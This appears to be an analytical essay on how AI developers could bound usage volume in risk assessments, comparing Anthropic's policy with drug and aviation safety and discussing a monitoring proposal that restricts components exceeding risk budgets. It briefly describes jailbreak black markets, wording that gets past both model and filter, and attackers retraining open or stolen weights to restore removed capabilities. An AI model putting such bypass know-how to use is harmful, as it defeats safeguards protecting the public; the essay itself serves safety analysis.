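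The policy's reporting schedule doesn't depend on usage volume either. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report, the public may be relying on information that is seven months old. At the growth rate of Google's API traffic, volume would have risen 2.4-fold by then. Between reports, the policy requires an extra analysis for significantly more capable public models. It also requires one within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A tenfold rise in the use of an existing model would not by itself require an extra analysis.

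Earlier versions of the policy included a margin for growth in the scale of the models rather than in their use. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the required sixfold buffer, because it could not predict capabilities that confidently. A sixfold buffer for use would be easier to apply, since a company can check usage in its own traffic records.

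No developer appears to have published a numerical usage volume that would trigger a new risk assessment. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework define their thresholds by capability. Triggers based on the number of users exist only in law, as in China's draft rules for companion chatbots.

For deliberate misuse, the main number to track is how many attackers there are. Anthropic says it monitors for changes in this number but gives no baseline. Two of its existing activities could supply a rough one. Anthropic classes biological misuse as one of seven harm areas in its September 2026 threat report, so it could publish how many such cases it disrupts in each period. It also looks for black markets in jailbreaks, partly to learn whether they sell for more than the reward of up to $45,000 it offers for a novel universal jailbreak.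 A rising price would suggest that more people, or richer ones, want to get past the filters. Neither measure counts attackers who go unnoticed, but a sharp rise in either would be a reason to reassess.

A published number would not stop a developer from changing its usage limit, but it would make the change visible. The developer would have to openly raise a volume trigger from 400 million conversations to a billion, whereas it can reinterpret "highly relied on" without editing the policy. On thezvi, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026, and one of those updates revised the threshold for novel weapons, though such changes may be improvements.

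### Continual estimation instead of fixed dates

A developer could also update its estimate after every interaction. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitoring system that does this. It observes what an AI system receives and does, predicts the next exchange, and treats a bad prediction as a sign that something may have changed. It then infers whether the likely source is the training data, the hardware or the model. Each of these has a risk budget, the highest risk the operator will accept from it. When a component's estimated risk exceeds its budget, the monitoring system restricts that component, for instance by reducing the computing power available.

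The monitor can't observe risk directly and has to work from its own ratings. Banerjee and Raju prove that

chance of exceeding the budget ≤ chance that the rating misses an excess + chance that the rating exceeds its own threshold

If those chances are 1% and 4%, the true risk exceeds the budget at most 5% of the time. This result covers one component at one moment. To cover all three components over many interactions, the proof requires the chances for each component in each interaction to add up to no more than the overall allowance. With a million interactions and an overall allowance of 5%, each of these chances can average only about 1 in 60 million. The operator would have to show that the monitor misses excess risk even less often than that, which is as hard as showing that a model almost never fails.

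The budgets also limit risk at each moment rather than over a year. An operator that runs ten times as many copies of a model could keep each copy within budget while total harm rises tenfold. To prevent this, the operator would have to divide a yearly tolerance by the expected volume, which again requires a bound on that volume.

Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold. They call exact agreement between ratings and true risk "a validation target, not a default property", and note that successive AI interactions often depend on one another. The proposal is most promising for detecting changes in use between scheduled assessments, because a new kind of user would produce exchanges the monitor had not predicted.

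### Medicines: small trials and counted doses

Drug regulators have long approved drugs even though trials could not reveal their rarest effects. ICH E1, international guidance from 1994, suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken a drug before it is approved for long-term use against a non-life-threatening condition. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500, which would mean 2,000 cases among a million patients.

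The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield shows how monitoring after release can reveal a risk that trials were too small to confirm. About 10,000 infants received it in trials, and five developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, too few to establish a link. The United States licensed the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had received 15 reports of the condition after about 1.5 million doses, and recommended suspending the vaccine's use. The maker withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. The trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000.

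The Centers could judge those 15 reports because they knew roughly how many doses doctors had given. EU law requires a drug company's periodic safety reports to include its sales volume and an estimate of how many people have taken the product. These reports are normally due every six months for the first two years on the market, yearly for the next two, and every three years after that. Anthropic's risk reports are at least as frequent but contain no equivalent of the sales figure. Including such a figure is the easiest part of the medical system for AI developers to copy.

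Other parts of the comparison with drugs don't carry over to AI. A drug stays chemically the same for decades, so evidence about it accumulates, whereas OpenAI released four main models between March and September 2026. Some users search for ways to make a model fail and post them online, which patients don't do with drugs. A doctor who sees an unusual illness can report it and name the drug, but someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never connect the harm with the conversation.

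### Aircraft: a target per flight hour

Aviation regulators start from a tolerable number of accidents, as the worked example does. According to European guidance for large aircraft, past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all systems together may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. The regulators assumed about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours.

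A manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate directly. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to log those hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from tests of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

An AI developer could try the same with a model that wrongly answers one dangerous request in 10,000 and a filter that misses one harmful answer in 10,000. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 100 million gets through, and the developer could establish each rate with 30,000 trials without a failure. But wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter. If a tenth of the requests that get past the model also get past the filter, the combined rate is 1 in 100,000, a thousand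 times higher. Aircraft parts can share a weakness too, but engineers can separate their wiring and power supplies. Nobody has an equally reliable way to make two language models trained on similar text fail independently.

Airlines also can't increase their flying 14-fold in nine days, because manufacturers would have to build the aircraft first. Regulators therefore have time to act on an exposure estimate, but they don't always use it, so a trigger has to specify what happens when an estimate crosses it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration calculated that the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second 737 MAX crashed the following March.

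### Downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't cap or count how much the model is used. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one copy may serve a million customers and another may never be used. Licences can set conditions, but they offer little control, and criminals will ignore them. Meta's licences for its Llama models require a company to seek separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, but companies that pass that threshold later don't need it.

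The developer also can't withdraw a published model, so the bound has to cover the model's whole useful life, not just the months until the next assessment. If use quadruples each year, it doubles in six months but grows 64-fold in three years. The 64-fold figure probably overstates the volume, because most users move on to newer models, but attackers can keep using an old one for as long as they find it useful.

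For deliberate misuse, the assessor should assume that attackers face no safeguards and can make unlimited attempts. Attackers may also be able to restore knowledge that the developer kept out of training. Anthropic removed some training data to reduce Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous biological capabilities, and considers it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could undo this by training the model further. The risk then depends on what the model can do and how many people would misuse it, so the developer has to rely on capability tests before release. For ordinary harms such as bad medical advice, surveys and reports from hosting companies can give a partial count, but they can inform only the next release.

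Any bound based on access limits holds only as long as nobody steals the model's weights, because a thief could make a closed model downloadable. Anthropic's February report considers this scenario, including the release of a copy without safeguards, and judges it unlikely.

### Whether worst-case volumes would block useful systems

Critics of conservative bounds can point out that benefits also grow with use. Suppose that every million conversations about doses prevent 20 serious medication errors and cause one. That ratio is the same at any volume. An assessor who compared harm at the capacity ceiling with benefits at current use could reject a product that helps people, so harms and benefits need to be estimated at the same volume.

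Margins can also compound. An assessor who multiplies the volume by four, the failure rate by three and the severity by five has raised the estimate 60-fold, perhaps without noticing. It is better to state each margin separately or to apply a single margin to the final result.

As of February, Anthropic had not extended its filters to every use that might help a well-resourced team develop novel weapons, because doing so could slow beneficial research in the life sciences. It was not sure that the benefits of any way of making the risk very low would outweigh the harm to society. By July, its policy included plans for protections covering a wider set of uses once models reach the relevant threshold.

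Volume affects the comparison when harm grows faster than use, when a single failure would be a disaster, or when the victims are not the users, as with the women whose photographs Grok altered. In those cases, a high bound may justify capping use or delaying release. For more ordinary harms, a high bound mainly means more testing. In the worked example, allowing for fourfold growth adds nine million trials, or $90,000 at a cent each, and the developer can still release the product to everyone.
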